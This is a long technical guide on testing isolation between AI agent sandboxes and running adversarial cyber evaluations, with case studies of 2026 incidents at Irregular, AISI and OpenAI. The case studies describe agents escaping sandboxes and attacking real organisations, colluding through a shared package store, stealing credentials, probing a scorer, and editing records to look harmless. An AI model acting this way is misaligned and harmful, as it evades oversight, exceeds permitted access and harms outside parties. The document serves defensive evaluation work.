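Information may travel from sandbox 3 to sandbox 7 but not back, so each pair needs a test in both directions. Twenty agents in separate sandboxes make 20 × 19 = 380 directed pairs. Testing five channels for each directed pair takes 1,900 probes, not counting the controls.

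If each blocked request takes five seconds to time out, the test takes about eight minutes when all twenty sandboxes run their 95 probes at the same time. Running the 1,900 probes one after another would take about two hours and 40 minutes. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so a hundred agents would need 49,500 probes, and an evaluator might then prefer to test a sample.

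A random sample is more likely to catch a fault that affects many pairs than one that affects few. Suppose the evaluator tests one channel on 60 of the 380 pairs, chosen at random. If one sandbox is open to all the others, 19 pairs leak, and the sample misses all of them about 3.5% of the time. If just one pair leaks, the sample misses it 84% of the time. A sensible sample therefore deliberately includes pairs on the same host, pairs on different hosts, and any sandbox with unusual settings.

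### What sixty clean trials show

If *n* independent trials produce no leak, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a leak per trial is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 60 trials, the bound is 4.9%. If every trial had a 5% chance of leaking, 60 trials would all pass without a leak only about one time in 20.

Even taken at face value, this is not very reassuring. A 5% leak rate across 380 pairs would mean 19 leaking pairs on average.

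The formula suits faults that come and go, such as a clean-up job that sometimes finishes after the next run has started. It doesn't suit a fixed misconfiguration, because every attempt gives the same result. If two containers share a network, every attempt to cross it succeeds, and if a firewall rule blocks the attempt, every repetition fails. Sixty repetitions of the same probe then provide no more evidence than one, and they don't test any route the probe doesn't use.

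If a test always uses the same timing, a timing fault can appear on every run or on none. In Casheekar and Tangirala's replay, the interference appeared only when the first run's write was delayed, so a test without a delay could have passed thousands of times. Evaluators should vary the delays and the order in which sandboxes start between repetitions.

An agent that searches for a way through is a bigger problem for the formula, because the bound describes only the trials the evaluator chose and the agent may try others. Suppose one of 1,000 internal addresses leads to another run. A test of 60 random addresses misses it 94% of the time, but an agent that tries all 1,000 finds it. Anthropic reports in an engineering post that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody had written down. In some cases,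 Claude models escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

Reporting which channels and pairs the test covered is better than giving a single leak probability. Another evaluator can check a claim such as "No marker crossed in 1,900 probes of these five channels" and can more easily notice which channels were not tested.

### Crash tests

Marker tests show whether information can cross between sandboxes, but an agent can disrupt others without sending them anything. To test for this, the evaluator causes a fault in one place and records which other agents it affects.

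Each sandbox runs the same small job every ten seconds, for example writing a file, doing a short calculation and requesting a package. The evaluator spends several minutes recording how long each job takes, then causes the fault and watches for jobs that fail or slow down. Looking only for crashes would miss slowdowns like those *Locked In, Leaked Out* measured between containers that were all still running.

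| Fault | Who should be affected | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one agent's sandbox | That agent | Whether the platform frees its resources |
| Fill one agent's disk | That agent | Free space on the host, and whether logs are still being saved |
| Shut down one host | The agents on that host | Whether replacements start with the same settings |
| Remove a shared service | The agents that use it | Whether they find another route |
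| Stop the harness | The runs it controls | How long their sandboxes keep running |

The evaluator compares the results with the failure domains predicted from the connection graph. Suppose each host runs four agents. If filling one agent's disk stops only that agent, the disk cap works. If it stops all four on the host, the cap has failed. If it stops seven, at least three are on other hosts, and the agents probably share some storage that is missing from the graph.

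Stopping a shared service can also reveal a security fault. If the outbound proxy stops, the agents should lose their connection. If the platform instead sends their traffic directly to the internet, the isolation has failed. The evaluator should repeat the marker test while the service is down and again after it returns, because it may restart with different settings.

Stopping the harness shows what happens to sandboxes when nothing supervises them. In the final test of *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the container disappeared within 149 seconds and made no further model requests. That delay is probably acceptable for a container without a network connection, but an agent with internet access could do a lot in that time.

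These tests should run on a copy of the platform or when nobody else is using it, because a test that crashes a badly isolated platform will stop other people's work.

### Can a score stand for security?

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* offers a quicker way to compare sandboxes. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores each layer's strength from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no enforcement, and 1 means a program can ignore the restriction, as with proxy settings in environment variables. A score of 2 means separate software enforces the restriction, 3 means the kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4 means the thing to protect or attack doesn't exist inside the sandbox. A second score, from 0 to 3, describes how finely an operator can adjust the restriction.

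The taxonomy recommends combining products and using the higher score on each layer. The table shows the strength scores for E2B, which runs Firecracker microVMs, alone and combined with a policy tool called Warden.

| Layer | Question | E2B | E2B with Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | What separates the agent from the host? | 4 | 4 |
| Resources | Can it exhaust the processor, memory or disk? | 4 | 4 |
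| Files | What can it read, write and delete? | 4 | 4 |
| Network | What can it communicate with? | 2 | 2 |
| Credentials | Can it see or steal secrets? | 1 | 2 |
| Actions | Can it perform destructive operations? | Not covered | 2 |
| Records | Can operators see what it did? | 1 | 2 |

The separate scores are useful because they show that a strong virtual machine doesn't protect passwords left inside it. They also give evaluators a decent checklist. But none of the seven layers covers whether two sandboxes can reach each other. Two sandboxes with excellent scores could share a writable package cache, and neither score would change.

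Under the full scoring rules, which aliathiullah reproduces in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a score based on documentation should not be treated as a security audit. Reviewers also score what a product can do when configured, even if the protection is off by default, though they have to note the difference. An evaluator who uses the defaults may therefore have a weaker sandbox than its score suggests. The scores also mostly describe the design, so E2B gets a 4 for its microVMs even if their engine goes without updates, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov found in the self-hosted version.

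*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, praises the taxonomy but notes that nearly all its scores for 26 products came from documentation. The article also points out that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, and that the score for records doesn't measure how quickly a person learns of a problem.

The article's attempt to score OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation environment from public information reveals another weakness. Much of the information was missing, but the network boundary seemed to deserve a 2, and the agents got through it. Yet under the taxonomy's rules, a product counts as having addressed data theft if its files, network and credentials layers all score at least 2, which E2B with Warden does.

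The taxonomy comes with a program, ast-probe, that tests a sandbox from the inside. Its results are better evidence than documentation, but according to aliathiullah, it mistakes some virtual machines for unprotected computers and can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox. Its network tests also contact only well-known public addresses. If an evaluator blocked the internet but left twenty sandboxes on one private network, those tests would all fail to connect, suggesting good isolation even though the sandboxes could still reach one another.

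The score can help an evaluator choose a product, or rule one out if the score is low. It doesn't replace a marker test on the finished platform, because it covers only one sandbox and a leak between agents involves at least two.

### Repeating the tests after every change

A clean test result applies only to the configuration tested. Someone might later add a shared cache, replace a network template or update the container software. If the change connected agents to one another, they would still complete their tasks normally. On METR's Hawk, one overly broad network rule would be enough to connect them.

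Some platforms check for changes automatically. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* describes recording eight hashes of the container image, code, settings and model files. Agent runs start only if all eight still match. This catches changes to those files, but not to an outside service or a firewall that the files don't describe.

*Parallax* (2026), which describes a security design for agents, tests the sandbox's behaviour instead. Whenever the agent process starts, before it calls a model, it tries to write a file on the host, read a known host file, connect to a forbidden address and access the program that supervises it. All four attempts should fail. The system logs the results, so if something goes wrong later, investigators can check whether the sandbox was working when the agent started. None of the four probes contacts another agent's sandbox, so a platform that runs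 many agents would need to add marker tests between agents.

An evaluator can combine these approaches. At every launch, the evaluator compares the hashes and runs a few marker tests, including one pair on the same host and one on different hosts. The evaluator runs the full set of probes after any change to the network, storage, credentials, shared services or underlying software. Crash tests take longer and cause more disruption, but the evaluator also needs to repeat them after changing the resource caps or moving sandboxes to different hosts.

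If a repeated test fails, the fault may have begun at any time since the last clean test. The evaluator should stop launching runs, find out when the configuration changed, and check every run since then for contact with other agents. If the evaluator can't tell from the records when it changed, all the runs since the last clean test are in doubt.

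## Running adversarial tests and stopping them

After checking the isolation, the evaluator can run adversarial tests. In some, people try to trick or attack an agent, as in Agents of Chaos. In others, the agent's task is to break into a practice network. If the isolation around an attacking agent fails, the agent reaches the open internet with instructions to break into something. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all broke into real organisations this way, in tests run by one outside firm.

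### What to settle before launch

The evaluator should write a plan before an adversarial test and get everyone involved to agree to it. The table gives an example plan for a test in which twenty agents attack a simulated company.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agents may attack three listed machines and nothing else |
| Targets | Exact addresses, and a company name that no real organisation uses |
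| Consent | Written permission from each target's owner and from anyone taking part |
| Data | Invented customer records |
| Accounts | Disposable accounts, separate for each run |
| Responsible person | A named person on duty for the whole batch, with a deputy |
| Stop conditions | Contact with an unlisted machine, real personal data, or missing logs |
| Shutdown | A timed rehearsal before the first run |

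The scope comes first because the other items depend on it. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments*, testers should also list what is excluded and enforce the scope through network settings and permissions. In a multi-agent system, they should test each path between agents separately before testing the whole chain.

The agents need to know the scope too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If such a claim is false, the agent may treat a real website as part of the simulation, whereas an instruction would apply either way.

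Evaluators should check that no real organisation has the fictional target's name, and repeat the check before every run because people keep registering new web domains. Nobody can register a domain ending in ".test", so such a name is safe, but the agent can tell from it that the target is artificial.

A company can agree to an attack on its website, but it can't agree on behalf of the cloud provider that hosts the site or the customers whose data it holds. Using invented data solves this for the customers but not for the cloud provider.

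The task also needs a legitimate solution. Anthropic warns that when a target is offline, agents often look for other ways to finish, which may take them out of scope. Evaluators should let the agent abort the task. In one of the incidents below, a Claude model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to do so.

### Protecting the testers' tools and records

A testing platform can hold attack tools, models without their usual safeguards and records of successful attacks, so outsiders have reasons to break into it. METR (2026) reported two such attempts on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key for calling public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, they probed its public infrastructure and tried and failed to get internal data through an address that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that they accessed no sensitive information in either case.

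The agents under test may also be able to delete evidence or block a shutdown if they can reach the monitoring software. During AISI's test in July, an agent edited its earlier GitHub activity to look harmless after its proposed code change was publicly challenged. The agent had its own GitHub accounts, and AISI could still reconstruct what had happened. Straiker, though it sells security products, makes a sound proposal to run control, record-keeping and shutdown on separate hardware or an independently managed service, outside the agents' failure domain.

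Secure logs can still mislead readers because they contain text that the agent wrote. When Anthropic tested its newer after-the-fact monitors on three incidents, the monitors missed one because the agent's reasoning led the monitoring model to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor should also check records that the agent can't write to, such as the proxy's list of addresses contacted. Logs from a cyber test may also contain working attacks and stolen passwords, so reviewers should open them on an isolated machine.

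### Simulated networks, approved targets and the open internet

Evaluators can let an attacking agent loose in three kinds of environment.

| Environment | Realism | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, no internet | Limited to what the evaluator built | Low while the isolation holds |
| Approved live targets | Real software, with its real settings and defences | Falls mainly on owners who agreed, but a wrong address or shared hosting can affect others |
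| Open internet | Closest to a human attacker's conditions | Extends to anyone the agent can contact |

Irregular, the testing firm involved in the 2026 cases, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. A model tested without access might look less dangerous than it is. AISI gave its agents internet access partly for this reason and partly so they could download tools. Agents don't need internet access just to get tools, because a prebuilt image or a read-only mirror can supply them.

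Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, suggests starting with simulated networks, then moving to monitored environments with authorised destinations, and allowing outside access only in exceptional cases. Even then, it recommends a list of destinations and human approval for any action that changes something. This order is sensible because an agent that strays out of scope in a simulation should not be given access to a live network.

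Greater realism also makes it harder for an agent to notice that it has left the test. Good simulations contain convincing company websites, so the agent can't assume that a convincing one is real. The evaluator has to enforce the boundary in the network rather than rely on the agent to recognise it.

### The misconfigured tests at Irregular

Irregular runs cyber tests for AI companies before they release their models. In a capture-the-flag test, the agent has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own past tests and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day.

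Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs examined. All six runs used environments from Irregular. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left access open. None of the prompts specified which systems were out of bounds.

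Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts from runs with internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. In September, it corrected the total to four incidents and seven runs.

| Model | Runs | What happened | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company with the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of real data | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
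| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's systems | No; it kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's systems when it couldn't reach its target | Yes, after concluding that the target was real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems | It had tried to abort the task earlier |

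Nothing blocked the models from getting online. A single attempt to contact an outside address before launch would have revealed the open connection, as long as it came from the machines the agents would use.

Detection was slow. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. The office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic in a letter for taking roughly three months to discover an incident from April. The fourth incident dates from January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months.

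In July, Anthropic attributed the behaviour mainly to the models' belief that everything was simulated, but it withdrew that confident explanation in September. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

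Other companies had the same problem with Irregular. OpenAI said that one of its models attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's (quoted in Willison, 2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's testing. Google, the last to disclose, confirmed that its Gemini model had inadvertently broken into three company systems in May (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026). The Meta and Google cases are less well documented here than Anthropic's, which has a detailed first-hand account.

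Irregular confirmed that all four companies' disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single evaluation scenario. A shared issue is plausible because every account gives unintended internet access as the cause. But a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, in which the first three incidents each came from a different scenario, and only one of those scenarios had a target with a real company's name.

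At an event on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he said staff had not set up the isolation as intended and that the fix took less than a day, but he had disclosed few technical details by then. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish an evaluation, which fits his explanation. A critic quoted by The Record objected that outsiders could not check the claims in the company's post.

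### AISI's test with the internet switched on

AISI's incident was different because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

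Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave by itself, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

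In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that human vigilance prevented some of the worst outcomes, which no technical barrier would have stopped.

No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to, but the agents could contact the outside world. AISI had judged this risk acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Some prompts contained mistakes that led agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope, though agents with correct instructions misbehaved too.

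The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not detect unusual outgoing traffic until the morning of 28 July. Staff terminated every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert.

A test for unintended internet access would have caught Irregular's mistake, but AISI's set-up would have passed because it worked as designed. AISI needed tighter limits on permitted connections, and human or automated monitoring of those connections during the run.

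### What the organisations changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. By the end of August, it had moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and introduced a classifier, a program that labels an agent's actions as they happen. If the classifier detects an attempt to escape or unexpected internet access, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

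Outside organisations that test unreleased Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to similar rules. By default, the sandbox can contact only the model's interface, with the keys kept outside the sandbox, and testers have to verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They also have to monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic live. Outside evaluations have resumed on these terms.

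These rules are a stricter safeguard than relying on newer models to behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they could behave differently on a real network.

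Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It says it is expanding manual review of what models do, and it plans to document each test's assumptions with its customers and recheck fictional names before every run. Its promised white paper on safe cyber testing had no publication date when The Record reported on it.

AISI announced that it was building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. Internet access now requires a specific justification. AISI is also auditing past evaluations and adding checks that tasks have an intended solution.

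The main change since October is more outside scrutiny. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. This should make it easier to check Anthropic's account of its incidents, but it doesn't isolate agents from one another.

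The SC Media opinion column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* raises a problem that these changes only partly address. Months after a test, a customer may need to know whether its runs used a configuration later found to be faulty. If the tester saves the network settings and software version with every run, a simple search can answer that. Anthropic had to search transcripts for signs of internet access, and missed some the first time.

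### Noticing a problem in time

Ordinary security monitoring works poorly in a cyber test because the agents are supposed to attack things. Irregular reports that its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose one run in 10,000 goes wrong, and a monitor catches it but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. The monitor then raises about 101 alerts, and only one is real. If each takes half an hour to assess, staff need about 50 hours to check them all.

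A monitor given the list of permitted targets can avoid most of this work. It only has to check whether an action's target is on the list, rather than whether the action looks like an attack. In a sandbox that should be offline, any successful outside connection is a reason to stop the test.

Some problems are visible only across a batch of agents. Suppose an alert requires ten refused connections from one agent within an hour. If twenty agents each try three times to reach the same unlisted machine, their 60 refused connections trigger no alert. The monitor should therefore count refused connections by destination, shared service and credential as well as by agent. It should also look for the same unusual text in several agents' messages, which may mean they have found a way to communicate.

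These counts require collecting all the agents' logs in one place that no agent can reach. The harness, proxy and shared services should send records there continuously, because a log saved only at the end of a run may disappear with the sandbox. The platform should raise an alert if the records stop arriving.

Someone then has to act on the alert. In June, OpenAI's responders let an evaluation continue after an early warning. Under the rule OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face attack, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Pausing is now the default when staff are uncertain, as they are expected to pause the relevant activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

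A problem can last longer than half an hour under this rule, because OpenAI has a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity. If both periods ran in full, the agents could act for an hour. According to its August report, OpenAI is still working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and on tools that stop all runs of a given type, agent or task. A classifier like Anthropic's, which blocks a command before it runs, avoids the delay for whatever it recognises.

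The person on duty needs the authority and technical access to stop the batch without asking the research team. Diario TI argues that the people who want to measure a model's full capability should not be the only ones who decide whether the test remains acceptable. The plan should also name who can approve a restart, preferably someone whose deadlines don't depend on the restart.

### Stopping twenty agents when one is suspected

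Suppose twenty agents attack a simulated network in five groups of four. Each group has its own host and chat server, and all twenty share a read-only package mirror. At 14:00, the monitor pages the person on duty because agent 6 has repeatedly tried to contact a machine outside its scope.

The platform should immediately cut agent 6's network connection and freeze its virtual machine. Stopping the harness's calls to the model would not be enough, because programs the agent has already started could keep running. Nobody should delete the sandbox yet. How many other agents to stop depends on what the responders know.

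| What the responders know | What to stop |
|---|---|
| Every attempt failed, and the records show no contact with other agents | Agent 6 |
| Agent 6 sent messages to its teammates, or may have left its container | Its group of four |
| An attempt succeeded through a network rule that all the agents share | All twenty |
| Agent 6 changed the package mirror or used a shared credential | All twenty |
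| The records are incomplete | All twenty |

At 14:10, the responders see in the chat log that agent 6 gave its teammates the address of the forbidden machine, so they freeze agents 5, 7 and 8. At 14:20, they find that one of agent 6's attempts succeeded. All twenty sandboxes use the same network template, so the other 16 agents probably have the same opening, even if they haven't noticed it. The responders freeze them too. If the responders had still been unsure at 14:30, the safest reading of OpenAI's rule for this batch would have meant pausing all twenty agents.

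For a dangerous cyber test, it is usually better to freeze the whole batch at 14:00 and release groups as the responders clear them. Pausing twenty agents for half an hour loses ten agent-hours, but an agent that keeps attacking an outsider may cause irreversible damage. For an ordinary coding benchmark with separate sandboxes, freezing only the suspected agent is often enough at first.

The responders should save whatever would disappear soonest:

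1. the virtual machine's working memory
2. logs from the mirror, chat server and proxy, which other activity may overwrite
3. a snapshot of the agent's disk
4. the transcript, network rules, software versions and list of credentials issued

If an agent is harming someone outside, the responders should cut the connection before doing any of these, even if that destroys some evidence. They should also revoke the agent's credentials at once, but keep its accounts and their contents. OpenAI did something similar on 5 July, when it took its compromised package store offline, preserved the storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

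Stopping the sandboxes does not remove what the agents have left elsewhere. The package that Mythos 5 published stayed online for about an hour, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had created. Responders need to list every outside account, message and file, contact the people affected, and ask the services involved to preserve evidence before deleting anything.

Before restarting, the evaluator has to close the opening and repeat the marker tests. All twenty runs should start again from clean sandboxes, because their results may reflect the forbidden connection or agent 6's messages. Keeping only the runs that show no sign of the connection or messages would also bias the score if successful agents were more likely to have found the opening.

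A rehearsal can test this sequence with a harmless script in place of agent 6. The evaluator triggers an alert without telling the person on duty when it will come, then measures the time until the last of the twenty sandboxes stops sending traffic. At least one rehearsal should take place at night with the first person on call unavailable. Another should begin with the harness already down, to check that the shutdown command works without it.

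## How isolation between agents failed at OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation passed messages between sandboxes that should have been separate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. They did most of this through one shared service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. OpenAI staff had found agents' messages on that service two weeks before the break-in.

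Most of the public account comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated some of the events for METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later. Their investigation did not cover incidents from earlier training, OpenAI's response or its repairs, and it did not aim to confirm OpenAI's report. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and say those agents were often unreliable.

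Independent evidence therefore supports the accounts of the messaging and the attack. Outsiders rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the platform's layout, the early warnings and the repairs. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its key findings.

### The intended layout

OpenAI gave each run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. It intended some runs to have no internet connection. Others could fetch web pages through a central service called WebCache. Agents installed software from an internal package store built on Artifactory, a commercial product, so they didn't have to contact public package indexes themselves.

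According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most training and evaluation runs were meant to be isolated from one another. In the rest, OpenAI enabled a tool that let agents delegate work and exchange messages.

A connection graph of this layout would have shown two problems. Agents could both write to the store and read from it, so it linked every run that used it. The store also connected to the internet to download packages, which gave agents an indirect route to the internet.

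Many runs used the same credential for the store. OpenAI wanted its network controls to trace each activity to the model responsible, and sharing a credential makes that harder.

### From a stray file to an outage

Agents wrote their first known file to the store on 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent needed online documents that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the store and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file.

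On 13 May, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. They used the shared credential as OpenAI had issued it, so isolation between agents failed without a break-in. The notes stayed in the store, so isolation between one run and later runs also failed.

By 26 May, agents had found a way, partly by using information from the notes, to make the store send internet requests for them, so their isolation from the outside world had failed too. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

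Like the store, WebCache was a shared service that agents could use to reach outside their environment. Also on 26 May, agents in unrelated research used it to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay for further web requests. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July attack.

The activity became more serious in ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can turn a software weakness into a working attack. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning of its internal network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

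The agents kept control of the store for another week. Late on 4 July, the volume of their activity made it unavailable. The outage was serious in itself, because the failure of a shared store affects every run that needs packages, but it also led responders to the compromise. Investigating on 5 July, they found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and added programs that could run commands.

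### A repair that lasted two days

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the store. It removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the known route to administrator control and restricted the requests agents could make. The rebuild also erased the messages as a side effect. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations the next day.

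Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt store went online, an agent reached the internet through it again. By that afternoon, agents were also exchanging messages. They had found another part of the store where they could leave text without the credential that OpenAI had removed.

The repair had closed the routes that responders knew about, but all the agents could still write to the store, and the store could still reach the internet. A marker test between two sandboxes might have exposed the problem before 7 July, but only if the testers had tried every way of leaving something in the store, because looking for the old message files would have found nothing.

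On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers, so the boundary between agent and host failed as well. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it, and it got out through the store instead.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them (58%) joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the message board. The 58% figure doesn't generalize to all agents, because those on the board had usually gone looking for a way to cheat and could read the same proposals many times. Some agents read about the attack and refused to take part.

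On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents broke through Hugging Face's own security boundaries. They ran their code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the company, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

The two investigations differ on what the agents were looking for there. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, it is disputed whether the attack reached an answer key. OpenAI says the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

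Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. In a passage quoted by Scientific American, the company described thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" and said it did not know which language model was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring alert flagged unusual use of identities connected with the package store. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a service that stores OpenAI's credentials and took over a machine that hosted part of the package store. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs and linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, partly by finding stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

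### Separating the causes

The shared store was the most important cause, because it connected the agents both to one another and to the internet. Wijk and colleagues' independent findings support this. They explain that the store's software does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could notice others installing packages even before any tried to communicate. Agents also replaced a trusted software image in the store's cache with their own. OpenAI found no sign that any run used the replacement, but a run that did would have started with software chosen by another run's agent.

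The shared credential made it easy for agents to message each other early on and gave them a starting point for taking over the store. OpenAI had removed it from new runs before the July evaluation, but messaging returned within three days. Separate credentials would not have kept the agents apart either, because the store accepted some writes without a login.

**Leftover state** let the agents build on work from earlier runs. New groups of agents started on 10 and 11 July, and many of them found a board that already held plans, tools and stolen credentials. Deleting messages did not always remove information that later agents could use. On 19 July, agents running a different model recovered key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store's cache, and used it to regain administrator access.

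State also survived in the main model, which OpenAI trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. In a training run that contributed to this model, serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more frequent. OpenAI believes that the habit began as a side effect of teaching models to work in teams and that training then reinforced it. Rebuilding the store could not remove the habit, so the July agents were probably more likely to look for a new message board than agents without that training.

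The weak host boundary made the damage worse but doesn't seem to have been the decisive fault. Controlling its virtual machine did not get the second agent past the outbound network controls on 9 July. The takeover on 19 July began in one of the store's own containers, where agents used a publicly known flaw in the machine's kernel. OpenAI says the agents' activity against its own systems did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack.

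**Unsolvable tasks** gave agents a reason to look for another way to succeed. Before the incident, ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

A task that no model has solved may still be solvable, but Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually received impossible tasks. Time probably mattered too, since agents joined the board more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, and agents stuck on hard tasks tend to use more of it. In May, agents had likewise turned to the store after failing to get files their tasks required.

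Removing broken tasks would have reduced the number of agents looking for a way out, but it would still have been there. In a batch of tens of thousands, even a small share of persistent agents could have found it.

Because OpenAI responded slowly, a fault it could have contained became an attack on another company. Staff noticed the messages in late May, eight weeks before the shutdown. On 27 June, responders found the messages again, along with agents using the store to move through the network. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

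OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Those monitors were not running on these evaluations, and OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Even a perfect monitor would not have been enough. The June alert came 14 days before the breach, but the people who investigated it let the run continue, so OpenAI needed a rule for when to stop a run at least as much as it needed an earlier alert.

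### What the repairs change

OpenAI announced changes for each of these causes. Some took effect on 20 July, and others were still in development when it published its August report.

| Cause | Change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store, as a link between agents | OpenAI removed it from the research environment | Agents could find another service that they share |
| Shared store, as a way out | Two independent network layers, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster | Both layers could permit the same unsafe service |
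| Shared credential | OpenAI removed it from new runs in early July | Another service could rely on a shared credential |
| Leftover state | OpenAI disabled 311 repositories used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts and rebuilt the affected cluster and storage | Models keep what they learned in training |
| Weak host boundary | Each research sandbox runs in a microVM | Supporting services may have weaker protection |
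| Unsolvable tasks | Training rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | An agent may not recognise that a task is broken |
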